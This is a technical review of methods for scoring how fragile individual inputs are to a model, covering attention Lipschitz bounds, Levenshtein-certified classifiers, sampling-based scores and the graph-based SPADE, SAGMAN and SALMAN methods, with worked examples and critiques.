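‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ maxᵢ ‖M(pᵢ)‖)

X holds the token vectors, A holds the weights that determine which tokens attend to which, and W_V holds the weights that determine what each token passes on. P is the table of attention weights, and its row pᵢ shows how token i divides its attention. The first term in the brackets covers changes that pass through while the attention weights stay fixed, and the second covers changes in the attention weights.

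M(pᵢ) is the Jacobian of softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to one. Its norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. The attention weights are most easily upset when a token splits its attention equally between two others, which gives the highest possible limit, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The limit falls to 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.03, if the token gives 98% of its attention to one token and 1% to each of two others, and to 0.01 if it spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens.

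On a large vision transformer, this limit on the softmax term was 3.5% too high on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. The full bound was also tighter than earlier ones, but it covers only one block. Multiplying the bounds of successive layers compounds the error. If each of 12 bounds were twice the true value, their product would be 4,096 times too high. The excess can also differ between inputs, which can change their ranking.

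Training experiments suggest that the slope matters for robustness. Yudin and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty on attention patterns that have a steep softmax. Its Jacobian norms fell, and its accuracy under one attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while its accuracy on clean images dropped from 91.1% to 88.8%. For language models, Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, penalized the norms of the Jacobian and the Hessian, which describes how the slope changes. The models became more robust to shifts in their word vectors and to the masking of whole words. These results are about whole models, though, and a penalty can make a model more robust on average even if the slope poorly predicts which of two texts is more fragile.

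Ranking texts of mixed length by slope could push long ones towards the fragile end simply because they are long. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports that the local Lipschitz constant of self-attention in BERT and GPT-2, measured on real text, grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of tokens. At that rate, a text 16 times as long would have about twice the slope.

### What a slope in embedding space misses

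Replacing a token swaps one embedding vector for another, so a guarantee that the model's prediction won't change within some distance of an input may cover no other text. For example, if the guarantee holds within a distance of 0.5 around a review, but replacing any token moves the input by at least 1.2, the guarantee is correct but covers only the original review.

Direction matters as well as steepness. If an edit replaces a token with vector a by one with vector b, the margin changes by approximately

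∇g · (b − a)

where ∇g is the gradient of the margin with respect to that token's vector. The slope may be very steep, but if all acceptable synonyms lie at right angles to the gradient, the estimated change is zero. A text with a gentler slope may have a synonym that lies exactly in the harmful direction. The estimate can also fail because the step from a to b is long and the slope changes along the way.

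Insertions, deletions and typos that split a word change the number of token vectors, so there is no straight-line distance to measure between the original input and the changed one.

In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025) use the directional information in a Jacobian to find directions in which an input can move without changing the model's label probabilities, and others in which the probabilities change. To read the result, they have to project the new vectors back to words, so the input again changes in jumps.

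### Guarantees measured in edits

Another solution is to measure the slope per edit. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built a classifier called LipsLev for which they can prove

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × d(S, S′)

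for all texts S and S′, where d is the Levenshtein distance and G is a constant. The certified radius, a number of edits that provably cannot change the answer, is g(S)/G rounded down. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, no two edits can change the answer.

G is a product of one factor per layer. The factor for the first layer is the most that a single edit can change the list of character vectors. For an insertion or deletion, this is the length of one vector, and for a replacement it is the distance between two. The later factors are upper limits on how much each convolutional layer and the final classifier can magnify that change. In an ordinary classifier, G is too large to be useful. One such model for SST-2 was 89% accurate, but its G was about 2,850 and it had no certified texts. The researchers therefore divide each layer by its own factor during training, which keeps G at 1 or below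 but lowers accuracy, from 87% to 67% in one comparison on SST-2.

On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the model classified 74.8% of the test texts correctly. It was both correct and certified against any single edit on 38.8% of them, and against any two edits on 13.9%. Each certificate took one run of the model and about a hundredth of a second. The researchers checked the single-edit result by trying every edit, up to 85,686 versions of a text, which took about 29 seconds per text. They found that 62.1% of the texts were safe from any single edit, so about 23 in every 100 texts were safe but not certified.

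The certificate ranks texts in almost the same order as the margin does. With two labels, G is nearly the same for every text, apart from a small correction for the characters in the text, so dividing each margin by G barely changes the order. The method gives a guarantee in units that a reader can understand, but G varies too little to distinguish texts near which the output changes quickly from those near which it changes slowly.

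Longer texts look less fragile when the score counts distance in edits, the opposite of the pattern for distance in embeddings. Certified reviews in SST-2 averaged 127 characters and uncertified ones 98, and trying every edit showed the same tendency. The choice of distance may explain this difference, since one character is a smaller part of a longer text, but the models differ too.

LipsLev doesn't extend to transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles: tokenizers merge characters before the model processes them, transformers that read single characters perform poorly, and standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

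### Scores from sampled edits

The remaining approach, which needs neither gradients nor proofs, is to make many small edits to a text, run the model on each version and compare each output with the original output. The score is either the average difference or the largest.

Maloyan's 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, formalizes this for models that generate text. A measure called R_stab compares the next-token probabilities before and after an edit, step by step, typically by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

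JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. It can rank edits very differently from a count of changed answers. An edit that moves the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.09 but leaves the preferred answer the same. An edit that moves them from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 changes the answer but gives a divergence of only 0.0003.

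A second measure in the thesis, R_class, is the expected probability that a decision survives a small edit. Maloyan proves that, for localized attacks, a system's vulnerability V is at most 1 − R_class. Such a bound needs assumptions about how the attacker chooses edits, because an average over random edits doesn't limit an attacker who can try them all.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, apply a sampling method called RoMA to language models used as classifiers. RoMA estimates the probability that a random change within a set distance leaves the label unchanged. It makes up to 1,000 versions of each sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with neighbours from Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors. It uses only neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.65.

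RoMA records the runner-up label's confidence in each altered version of a sentence and fits a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary. If it only counted flips, all sentences with no flips in 1,000 versions would tie, even though their true flip rates could be as high as about 0.3%. Suppose the runner-up's confidence averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08. With two labels, it has to pass 0.5 to win, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 1 in 11,000.

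Fitting a curve separates sentences that would otherwise tie, but the result depends on the curve's far tail, where there are few or no observations. Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with exact counts on small networks and found errors of no more than 1%. An error of that size hardly matters for a sentence that fails 30% of the time, but it could easily reverse the order of two sentences that fail 0.1% and 0.5% of the time.

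Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, choose a set of positions in the text and use a language model to draw ten replacements for the words there, so that the replacements suit the rest of the sentence. They then compute the variance of the classifier's output, which ranges from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the replacements for "gorgeous" were all compatible with praise, and the variance was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "honest", and the variance was 0.58.

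Block sensitivity is the largest sum of group variances over all ways of dividing the text into non-overlapping groups of words. It is roughly the number of separate parts of the text that could each change the answer alone. Groups are necessary because replacing one adjective in the first review changes nothing, while replacing all three could make the review negative.

Hahn and colleagues designed block sensitivity to show how hard a task is, using a strong classifier's outputs in place of the correct answers. They found that it predicts which inputs are difficult for simple models. It is not a fragility score in the usual sense, because the replacements may change the meaning. For example, a classifier that calls "a painfully bleak ode to bad behavior" negative is probably right. To turn block sensitivity into a fragility score, a researcher would have to discard all replacements that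 change the correct answer.

Prompt sensitivity indices apply the same idea to rewordings of an instruction. PromptSensiScore averages the difference in performance between pairs of versions of the same prompt. POSIX, an index from 2024, uses probabilities. It takes the response y that the model gives to one version x and computes how much less or more likely the same response is under another version x′:

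|log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′)| / (number of tokens in y)

It then averages this over all ordered pairs of versions. It keeps the response fixed because, if the model wrote a new one for each version, the two texts would soon diverge, and part of the difference would come from random sampling.

### Model runs and sampling error

The scores differ enormously in how much computation they need for one text.

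| Score | What it needs | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the margin | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per rival label |
| CLEVER | Gradients | 512,000 forward and backward per rival label |
| Certified radius in edits | A specially trained network | 1 |
| Every single-character edit (SST-2) | Labels | Up to 33,742 |
| RoMA | Confidence scores | Up to 1,000 |
| Variance over all word groups, seven-word text | Confidence scores and a second model | 1,270 |
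| POSIX with ten versions | Log-probabilities | 10 responses and 90 scoring runs |

The figure for word groups comes from 127 possible groups with ten replacements each. A 20-word input has more than a million possible groups, so anyone computing block sensitivity has to leave most of them out. Considering only unbroken stretches of words would reduce the number to 210.

When a score is estimated from sampled edits, the number of edits also limits how small a difference between texts it can reliably detect. Suppose the model's answer changes under 10% of edits to one text and 12% of edits to another. With 100 random edits each, the first text will wrongly appear more fragile about 29% of the time. With 1,000 each, this falls to about 7%. In a large dataset, many texts next to each other in the ranking differ by less than two percentage points, so the middle of the ranking will be unreliable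 even if the two ends are reliable.

A score based on the worst sampled edit depends on how many edits are sampled. If one edit in 1,000 changes the answer, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. The largest difference also tends to grow as more edits are sampled, so the same text will usually look more fragile with 500 samples than with 50.

More runs reduce the sampling error in the score, but they can't correct the error caused by a poor choice of edits. For example, Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours, even though swapping them changes the meaning of the input.

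## Comparing distances between inputs with distances between outputs

CLEVER, RoMA and similar scores require running the model at many points around each input. In *SPADE*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021) avoid these extra runs by comparing the inputs in a dataset with one another. If two inputs are close together but the model's outputs for them are far apart, the output must change quickly somewhere between them. The method needs one run of the model per input and uses only the input and output vectors. The researchers present it as a test for machine learning models in general, but tried it mainly on image classifiers.

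### Two graphs of the same inputs

SPADE measures distances along graphs, which are sets of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. It uses two graphs with the same nodes, and each node is one input from the dataset. The input graph links each input to the k inputs closest to it, while the output graph links it to the k inputs whose outputs are closest to its own. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues compared images by their 784 pixel values and outputs by the classifier's ten label scores, mostly with k between 10 and 20.

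The method assumes that real data lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are numbers in each input. A straight line between two distant images passes through pixel patterns that don't look like recognisable images, while a path from neighbour to neighbour stays near the surface. Nearest neighbours are also more reliable than long distances. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) show in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* that noise in many dimensions makes all distances look similar, but an input's nearest neighbours still carry information about the surface.

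Every edge in SPADE's graphs has the same weight, so the graphs record which inputs are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Multiplying all of a model's outputs by 100 would make the model a hundred times as steep but leave its output graph unchanged. A ratio of graph distances is therefore not a slope in the ordinary sense. The unchanged graph doesn't harm a ranking, because the multiplication doesn't change any labels either.

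### Effective resistance

SPADE measures the distance between two nodes of a graph by their effective resistance, rather than by the number of edges on the shortest route. If every edge is a one-ohm resistor and a current of one ampere enters at node p and leaves at node q, the effective resistance in ohms equals the voltage between p and q. Resistances in a row add up, so two nodes joined by a single route have a resistance equal to the number of edges on that route. Any additional route makes the resistance smaller.

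A matrix called the graph Laplacian turns this into algebra. Let A be the table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and let D hold each node's number of edges, its degree, on the diagonal. The Laplacian is

L = D − A

For any list x that gives one number to each node,

xᵀLx = sum of (x_p − x_q)² over all edges

so this quantity is small when neighbours have similar numbers. If x holds the voltages, Lx gives the current that enters or leaves at each node. Let e be the list with 1 at p, −1 at q and 0 everywhere else. The voltages then satisfy Lx = e. L has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same amount to every voltage changes no current. The pseudoinverse L⁺ gets round this by choosing the voltages that average zero. The solution is x = L⁺e, and the resistance is the voltage difference between p and q:

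d(p, q) = eᵀL⁺e

This requires a connected graph. If no route joins two nodes, no current can flow between them and the resistance is infinite.

### Distance mapping distortion

The distance mapping distortion (DMD) of two inputs is their distance in the output graph divided by their distance in the input graph:

γ(p, q) = d_Y(p, q) / d_X(p, q)

X stands for the input side and Y for the output side. A large DMD means that the model gives two neighbouring inputs outputs that are far apart.

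Suppose that four inputs form a square in the input graph, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, and the path 1–2–3–4 in the output graph. The model has, in effect, removed the edge between 4 and 1. Each edge has a resistance of one ohm. Neighbouring corners of the square are connected by a one-ohm route and a three-ohm route in parallel, so the resistance between them is (1 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 3/4 ohm. Opposite corners are connected by two two-ohm routes, which give 1 ohm. On the path, only one route connects any two nodes, so the resistance in ohms is the number of steps between them.

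| Pair | Input distance | Output distance | DMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 | 3/4 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 4–1 | 3/4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The pair 4–1 stands out, with a DMD three times that of the other neighbours.

### Why one eigenvalue bounds every ratio

A dataset of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs, and Cheng and colleagues wanted to bound the largest DMD without checking them all. In matrix form, the DMD of a pair is

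γ(p, q) = eᵀL_Y⁺e / eᵀL_X⁺e

We can replace e with any list z whose numbers add up to zero. Every pair corresponds to one such list, so the largest ratio over all such lists is at least as large as the largest DMD.

At the maximum, no small change to z can raise the ratio. Setting its derivative to zero gives

L_Y⁺z = λL_X⁺z

where λ is the value of the ratio. Multiplying both sides by L_X gives L_X L_Y⁺z = λz. In other words, the matrix L_X L_Y⁺ stretches z by the factor λ without changing its direction, which makes z an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue. The matrix L_Y⁺L_X is the transpose of L_X L_Y⁺ and has the same eigenvalues. Therefore

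γ(p, q) ≤ λ_max(L_Y⁺L_X) for every pair p, q

The two sides are equal when the list e for some pair is itself an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. That happens in the four-point example. The square is the path plus the edge 4–1, so L_X = L_Y + eeᵀ, where e is the list for the pair 4–1. Let v = L_Y⁺e. Then

L_Y⁺L_X v = v + L_Y⁺e (eᵀL_Y⁺e) = v + 3v = 4v

because eᵀL_Y⁺e is the resistance between 4 and 1 on the path, which is 3. The other eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 0, so the largest is 4, exactly the DMD of the pair 4–1. In a larger graph, the best list z usually spreads over many nodes, and the eigenvalue can then be well above any pair's DMD.

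SPADE uses the largest eigenvalue as the score of the whole model. Cheng and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the model's best Lipschitz constant "under the manifold setting". In that setting, the constant is the smallest K for which d_Y ≤ K × d_X for every pair of inputs in the dataset, which is the largest DMD. It does not account for points outside the dataset, whereas a network's local Lipschitz constant covers every point in a region around an input.

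An iterative method computed the eigenvalue for CIFAR-10 in under three seconds at k = 10, with an error of 0.4%. Comparing every input with every other makes building the graphs the slower step for large datasets, but approximate neighbour searches reduce the number of comparisons for N inputs from N² to roughly N log N.

### Scores for edges and inputs

To rank inputs, SPADE also uses the eigenvectors of L_Y⁺L_X. Each eigenvector v gives one number to every input, and its eigenvalue is

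λ = vᵀL_X v / vᵀL_Y v

A large λ therefore means that the numbers differ a lot across edges of the input graph but only a little across edges of the output graph. This happens when two groups of inputs have many edges between them in the input graph and few in the output graph. If six edges join the groups in the input graph and one joins them in the output graph, the largest eigenvalue must be at least 6. Inputs in different groups tend to be close together before the model processes them and far apart afterwards.

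The score of an input-graph edge combines the r largest eigenvalues:

score(p, q) = sum of λᵢ (vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q))² for i = 1 to r

The score of an input is the average score of its edges in the input graph. In the four-point example, with the top eigenvector scaled so that vᵀL_Y v = 1, edge 4–1 scores 12 and the other three edges score 4/3 each. Inputs 1 and 4 therefore score 6.7, and inputs 2 and 3 score 1.3.

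Because an input's score is an average over its edges, an input with one edge of score 100 and nine of score 0 gets the same score as an input whose ten edges all score 10, although a worst-case measure would rate the first as far more fragile. Each edge also counts toward the scores of both inputs it connects. If the output changes sharply close to input 4 and is flat around input 1, we cannot tell from the edge between them which input is fragile.

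### The claim that the score grows as the cube of DMD

Cheng and colleagues state that an edge's score is proportional to the cube of its DMD. If that held for all edges, sorting by score would give the same order as sorting by DMD. To prove it, they write the list e for a pair as a combination of eigenvectors u of L_X L_Y⁺, each scaled so that uᵀL_X⁺u = 1. They then assume that one eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, dominates, so e ≈ αu. The input distance is then α², the output distance is α²λ, and the DMD is λ.

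The corresponding eigenvector in the score is v = βL_Y⁺u for some number β. Substituting it gives

score = λ(vᵀe)² = α²β²λ³

The last factor is the cube of the DMD, but the cube law also needs α² and β² to be the same for every edge. The input distance, α², varies between edges. The value of β² depends on how the eigenvectors are scaled, which is set by convention, since any multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector. The proof does not fix β, and the exponent depends on which β is chosen.

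| Scaling of the eigenvector | β² | Score of a pair along one eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| v = L_Y⁺u | 1 | Input distance × DMD³ |
| vᵀL_Y v = 1 | 1/λ | Input distance × DMD² |
| vᵀL_X v = 1 | 1/λ² | Input distance × DMD |

The second row is a common convention for problems with two matrices. In the third, the score is the output distance. The scaling can't be ignored as a common factor, because two edges along the same eigenvector have the same DMD, so comparing edges with different DMDs always involves different eigenvectors.

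The choice between setting β² = 1 and setting vᵀL_Y v = 1 can change a ranking. Suppose edge A has an input distance of 0.2 and a DMD of 10, and edge B has an input distance of 0.5 and a DMD of 7. With β² = 1, A scores 200 and B scores 171.5. With vᵀL_Y v = 1, A scores 20 and B scores 24.5, so B looks more fragile even though its DMD is lower.

The four-point example also shows that a cube law can fail for pairs that don't lie along one eigenvector. The pair 4–1 lies along one, and its score of 12 is exactly 3/4 × 4². The other three edges don't, and the DMD of 4–1 is three times theirs. A cube law would therefore make 4–1's score 27 times theirs, but it is 9 times theirs with the top eigenvector alone and 6 times with all three nonzero eigenvalues under the same scaling. The order is still right here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it in general. The score is best understood as a measure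 related to DMD that also gives weight to distance and to large divisions in the data.

### Results for image classifiers

The main test of the whole-model score used classifiers that had been adversarially trained at different strengths. Stronger training uses larger perturbations and generally makes a model more robust. On CIFAR-10, the score fell with each increase in training strength.

| Perturbation size in training | Score, k = 10 | Score, k = 20 |
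|---|---|---|
| None | 432 | 344 |
| 0.25 | 256 | 195 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 160 |
| 1 | 171 | 128 |
| 2 | 79 | 61 |

The score also fell on MNIST, but only from 42 to 33 at k = 10 and from 41 to 30 at k = 20. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, it fell from 649 to 274 at k = 10.

The result depends on how many neighbours the graphs use. With fewer than 10 neighbours on MNIST, the score failed to order the models by robustness, and the most strongly trained model was among those ranked wrongly. With 20 neighbours, the order was correct for all five models. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend using a fairly large number of neighbours. They left out the two most strongly trained CIFAR-10 models because the score needs connected graphs, and these models' output graphs were disconnected with both 10 and 20 neighbours.

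Small differences between scores deserve little weight. In the same paper's comparison of eigenvalue solvers, the scores at k = 10 without adversarial training are 99 for MNIST and 398 for CIFAR-10, compared with 42 and 432 in the main results. The models or images may have differed, but the gap on MNIST is six times the fall from 42 to 33.

The score also depends on which inputs the dataset contains. Cheng and colleagues compared four ordinary classifiers with versions trained using AugMix, a technique that makes models more robust to noise and similar damage. All four AugMix versions had lower scores on clean images, as expected, but higher scores on damaged images, where AugMix is supposed to help. For one network, ResNeXt, the scores on damaged images were 294 with AugMix and 52 without. One possible reason is that an ordinary classifier confuses many damaged images and no longer separates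 their classes clearly, which would shorten distances in the output graph and lower the score even though the classifier is failing.

These comparisons are between models, but a ranking has to work within one model, and the paper has less evidence for that. Without adversarial training, the 100 edges with the highest scores had an average DMD of 11.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.8 for 100 random edges. On MNIST, the averages were 6.6 and 3.1. These DMDs use shortest routes instead of resistance, so they are a partly independent check that the score finds pairs the model moves apart. However, as adversarial training became stronger on MNIST, the average for the top edges rose from 6.6 to 7.7, while the whole-model score fell.

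As a second check, Cheng and colleagues compared SPADE scores with the weights assigned by GAIRAT, a training method that gives less weight to images farther from the decision boundary. The 50 images with the lowest SPADE scores had much smaller weights than 50 random images. This supports the score for the most robust images, but the comparison did not include the 50 highest-scoring images. They also used the ranking to guide adversarial training and to choose images for CLEVER.

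### Resistance in large graphs

Effective resistance has a weakness that grows with the dataset. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that in large, well-connected graphs

d(p, q) ≈ 1/deg(p) + 1/deg(q)

where deg is a node's number of edges. The current meets most of its resistance on the few edges next to p and q. Between those neighbourhoods there are so many parallel routes that it flows almost freely, however far apart the two nodes are. The same thing happens to a random walk on the graph. The time it takes to go from p to q and back is proportional to the resistance, and by the time the walk comes near q, it has in effect forgotten where it started.

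In nearest-neighbour graphs, most nodes have similar degrees. If every node had about 10 edges in both graphs, every distance would be close to 0.2 and every DMD close to 1. The remaining differences would mostly reflect which inputs happen to have many neighbours. In simulations, von Luxburg and colleagues found that about 1,000 points are often enough for this effect, especially in high-dimensional data, and advise against using the raw distance even on graphs of moderate size.

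SPADE partly avoids the problem. The theorem requires node degrees that grow faster than the logarithm of the number of nodes, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so a graph of 10,000 images with k = 10 is a borderline case. Rupchin and Mucha (2026), in *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs*, simulated points on a two-dimensional surface and found that resistance in sparse graphs still carries information about where the points lie. But their graphs join all points within a fixed radius of each other, and image datasets have many more dimensions.

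The theorem also has an exception for bottlenecks, where only a few edges join two large parts of the graph. A good classifier produces this pattern in its output graph because it gathers each class into its own cluster, so resistance between clusters can stay high. The spectral scores should be less vulnerable to this than individual DMDs, since the largest eigenvalues respond to divisions between large groups. But this also suggests that the scores mostly identify inputs whose neighbours the model puts in another class, and are less informative about differences within a class.

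Damrich and colleagues correct the resistance by subtracting the two degree terms, with small adjustments for direct edges, and call the uncorrected version unsuitable for large graphs. On a noisy circle of 1,000 points, ten random extra edges badly distorted the shortest-route distances but hardly affected the corrected resistance. SPADE uses the uncorrected version, and its eigenvalue bound doesn't hold in the same form for the corrected one.

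### Different data points and the space between them

The most serious objection is that comparing data points may not show how the model behaves in the tiny region around one of them. Cheng and colleagues argue that DMD approximates the model's gradient as the distance between inputs approaches zero, but that distance never approaches zero in a real dataset.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are, using the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while attacks on this dataset typically change pixels by at most 0.031. On MNIST, the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. In both datasets, the largest change an attack typically makes is therefore about a seventh of the distance between the closest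 two images with different labels.

Suppose two images are 7 units apart and their outputs differ by 14. The average slope along the straight line between them is 2, so the slope must reach at least 2 somewhere on that line. But the output could be flat within 3 units of each image and change only in the middle, so that an attack of size 1 would not change the output for either image. A small difference between the outputs is even less informative, because the output could rise steeply and fall again between the images.

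A high score may even result from correct classification. On MNIST, without adversarial training, the digits 4 and 9 had the highest average scores. Many handwritten 4s look like 9s, so a good classifier must map some nearby inputs to distant outputs to label them correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still withstand every perturbation smaller than r. Such a classifier could have large DMDs between classes even though no input is fragile to perturbations of that size.

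Two models can also have identical SPADE scores but very different robustness. One model could match the other's output on every image in the dataset but have a narrow spike in its output right next to each image, so that a tiny perturbation would change its answer. Because SPADE uses outputs only at the data points, it would build the same two graphs for both models and give each image the same score in both.

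Trained networks have weaknesses of this kind. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial images lie from the surface of real data. For handwritten characters, they approximated the surface around each image using its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from the surface was almost the same as the length of the perturbation, so the attacks had moved the images nearly at right angles to the surface. SPADE compares the directions from an image to its neighbours, which run along the surface.

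Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a reason for this in a simple case. If all training data lie in a flat subspace, training never changes the parts of the first-layer weights that point out of it. Those parts keep their random starting values. They have no effect on any data point, but they make the output sensitive to changes that leave the subspace. For a network with m hidden units, k of them active on the input, and d input dimensions, ℓ of them outside the subspace, the slope in the outside directions is, with high probability, at least

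√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the units are active and half the dimensions lie outside the subspace, this is about 0.35. It can't be detected by comparing data points, because the difference between any two data points lies inside the subspace.

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that stay on the surface, although these were harder to produce. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks restricted to an approximation of the surface succeeded more often than ordinary ones. A method that compares neighbours is more likely to anticipate these attacks than ones that leave the surface. The falling CIFAR-10 scores are also evidence that the stretching between data points and the steepness around them can be correlated, at least across models with different training. Only attacks on the ranked inputs can show whether they are also correlated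 across the inputs of one model.

Even a small edit to a text is visible and produces a separate data point, so the difference between two texts resembles a real edit more closely than the difference between two photographs resembles a change of 0.031 per pixel. Still, the nearest neighbour of a film review in a dataset is usually another review with its own wording and opinion, while an attack may replace a single adjective.

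### From images to graph networks

*SAGMAN* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to graph neural networks, models whose input is itself a graph. A typical task is to sort scientific papers by topic using their words and the citations between them. Each paper is a node, and a perturbation can change its words or its citations.

Using the given graph directly as the input graph produced a misleading ranking. The researchers tested it on Cora, a citation network of 2,485 papers, by selecting the 1% of nodes scored as most stable and the 1% scored as least stable. They perturbed these nodes with an attack called Nettack and measured the cosine similarity between each node's output before and after, where 1 means no change in direction. At the lowest attack level, the similarity was 0.90 for the supposedly stable nodes and 0.96 for the supposedly unstable ones, so the nodes scored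 as stable changed more. Plain nearest-neighbour graphs didn't work either. Under another attack, both groups had a similarity of 0.89.

SAGMAN therefore changes how it builds the graphs. It first represents each node by its position in the smoothest eigenvectors of the original graph's Laplacian, together with the node's own features. These eigenvectors approximately preserve the effective resistances. It then builds a dense nearest-neighbour graph, gives close neighbours more weight, and removes edges for which

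edge weight × effective resistance

is small, because other routes already connect their ends well. It prepares the output graph in the same way and then computes SPADE's edge and node scores. With these changes, the similarities on Cora were 0.99 for the stable group and 0.90 for the unstable one at the lowest attack level, and 0.97 and 0.81 at the highest.

Comparing only the most and least stable groups makes the ranking look more precise than it is. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, the researchers split all nodes into the most stable 20%, the middle 60% and the least stable 20%. They added random noise to the features and measured how far the output probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At a medium noise level, the average divergence was 0.09 for the most stable group, 0.16 for the middle group and 0.19 for the least stable group. The score separated the most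 stable nodes from the rest fairly well, but outputs for the least stable group moved only slightly more than those for the middle group.

The ranking also helped to choose targets. Nettack caused errors on 39 of the 40 Cora nodes selected by SAGMAN, compared with 37 when nodes were selected by model confidence and 29 with Nettack's default selection. Selecting by confidence gave most of the improvement over the default on Cora but none on Pubmed, where both methods led to 30 errors and SAGMAN's selection led to 33. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) uses SPADE's edge score in a defence that removes edges from a graph.

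SPADE and SAGMAN both focus on neighbours that a model moves apart. A model can also bring distant inputs together, and the largest eigenvalue of L_X⁺L_Y bounds how strongly it does so. In *SALMAN*, Cheng and colleagues apply the method to language models and use both kinds of distortion.

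## Scoring every text in a dataset from a language model's hidden states

SALMAN, which Cheng and colleagues published in August 2025, scores every text in a dataset in four steps:

1. Run the model on each text and reduce the text to two vectors, one from the first attention layer and one from the last.
2. Build an input graph from the first-layer vectors and an output graph from the last-layer vectors, linking each text to its k nearest neighbours.
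3. Remove the edges that other routes make redundant.
4. Compute the DMD between each text and its neighbours, and combine these values into one score.

The method uses no labels, gradients or edited texts.

### One vector per text

Pooling combines a text's token vectors into one vector, which makes it possible to measure distances between texts of different lengths. Another reason Cheng and colleagues give for pooling is that their graphs are supposed to approximate a smooth surface on which the data lie, and token vectors don't seem to lie on one.

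The best evidence for this is *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025). On a smooth surface with D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power D, so plotting that number against r on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line with slope D. The researchers counted the tokens around each token in four models and looked for sudden changes in the slope. They found significant changes around 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 40 of Mistral-7B's 32,016. These are small shares, but the surroundings of a token may not be smooth even if no significant change was found. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens, whereas a manifold has the same dimension everywhere. At short distances, it ranged from 9 to 220 across the middle half of Mistral's tokens.

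It is less clear that pooling fixes the problem. Robinson and colleagues argue that longer contexts don't reliably remove the irregularities, which can persist into a model's output. Their argument concerns sequences of separately embedded tokens, so it doesn't establish whether the irregularities remain after attention and pooling. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its theory on the assumption that hidden states lie on a smooth manifold. Cheng and colleagues don't report a test of their pooled vectors like the one that token vectors failed.

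They give randomness as another reason for pooling. When they ran BERT repeatedly on the same passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the embeddings of the decoded tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.23 between runs, compared with 1.00 for the pooled vectors. However, this difference comes mostly from reading the hidden states before any tokens are randomly chosen. With dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) disabled, the hidden states for a given input are the same in every run, with or without pooling.

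The pooling formula itself leaves several choices open. Let A be the output of an attention layer for a text of T tokens. Cheng and colleagues average A over the attention heads, which gives a table Ā with one row per token and, in BERT-base, 768 columns. They then apply a softmax over the tokens to get weights α and compute

v = α₁Ā₁ + α₂Ā₂ + … + α_T Ā_T

where Āₜ is the row for token t. The formula needs one weight per token, but a softmax applied to this table produces 768 per token, one for each column. A programmer could average the columns first, use the length of each row, or keep a separate weight for every column. Each choice gives different vectors and possibly different neighbours.

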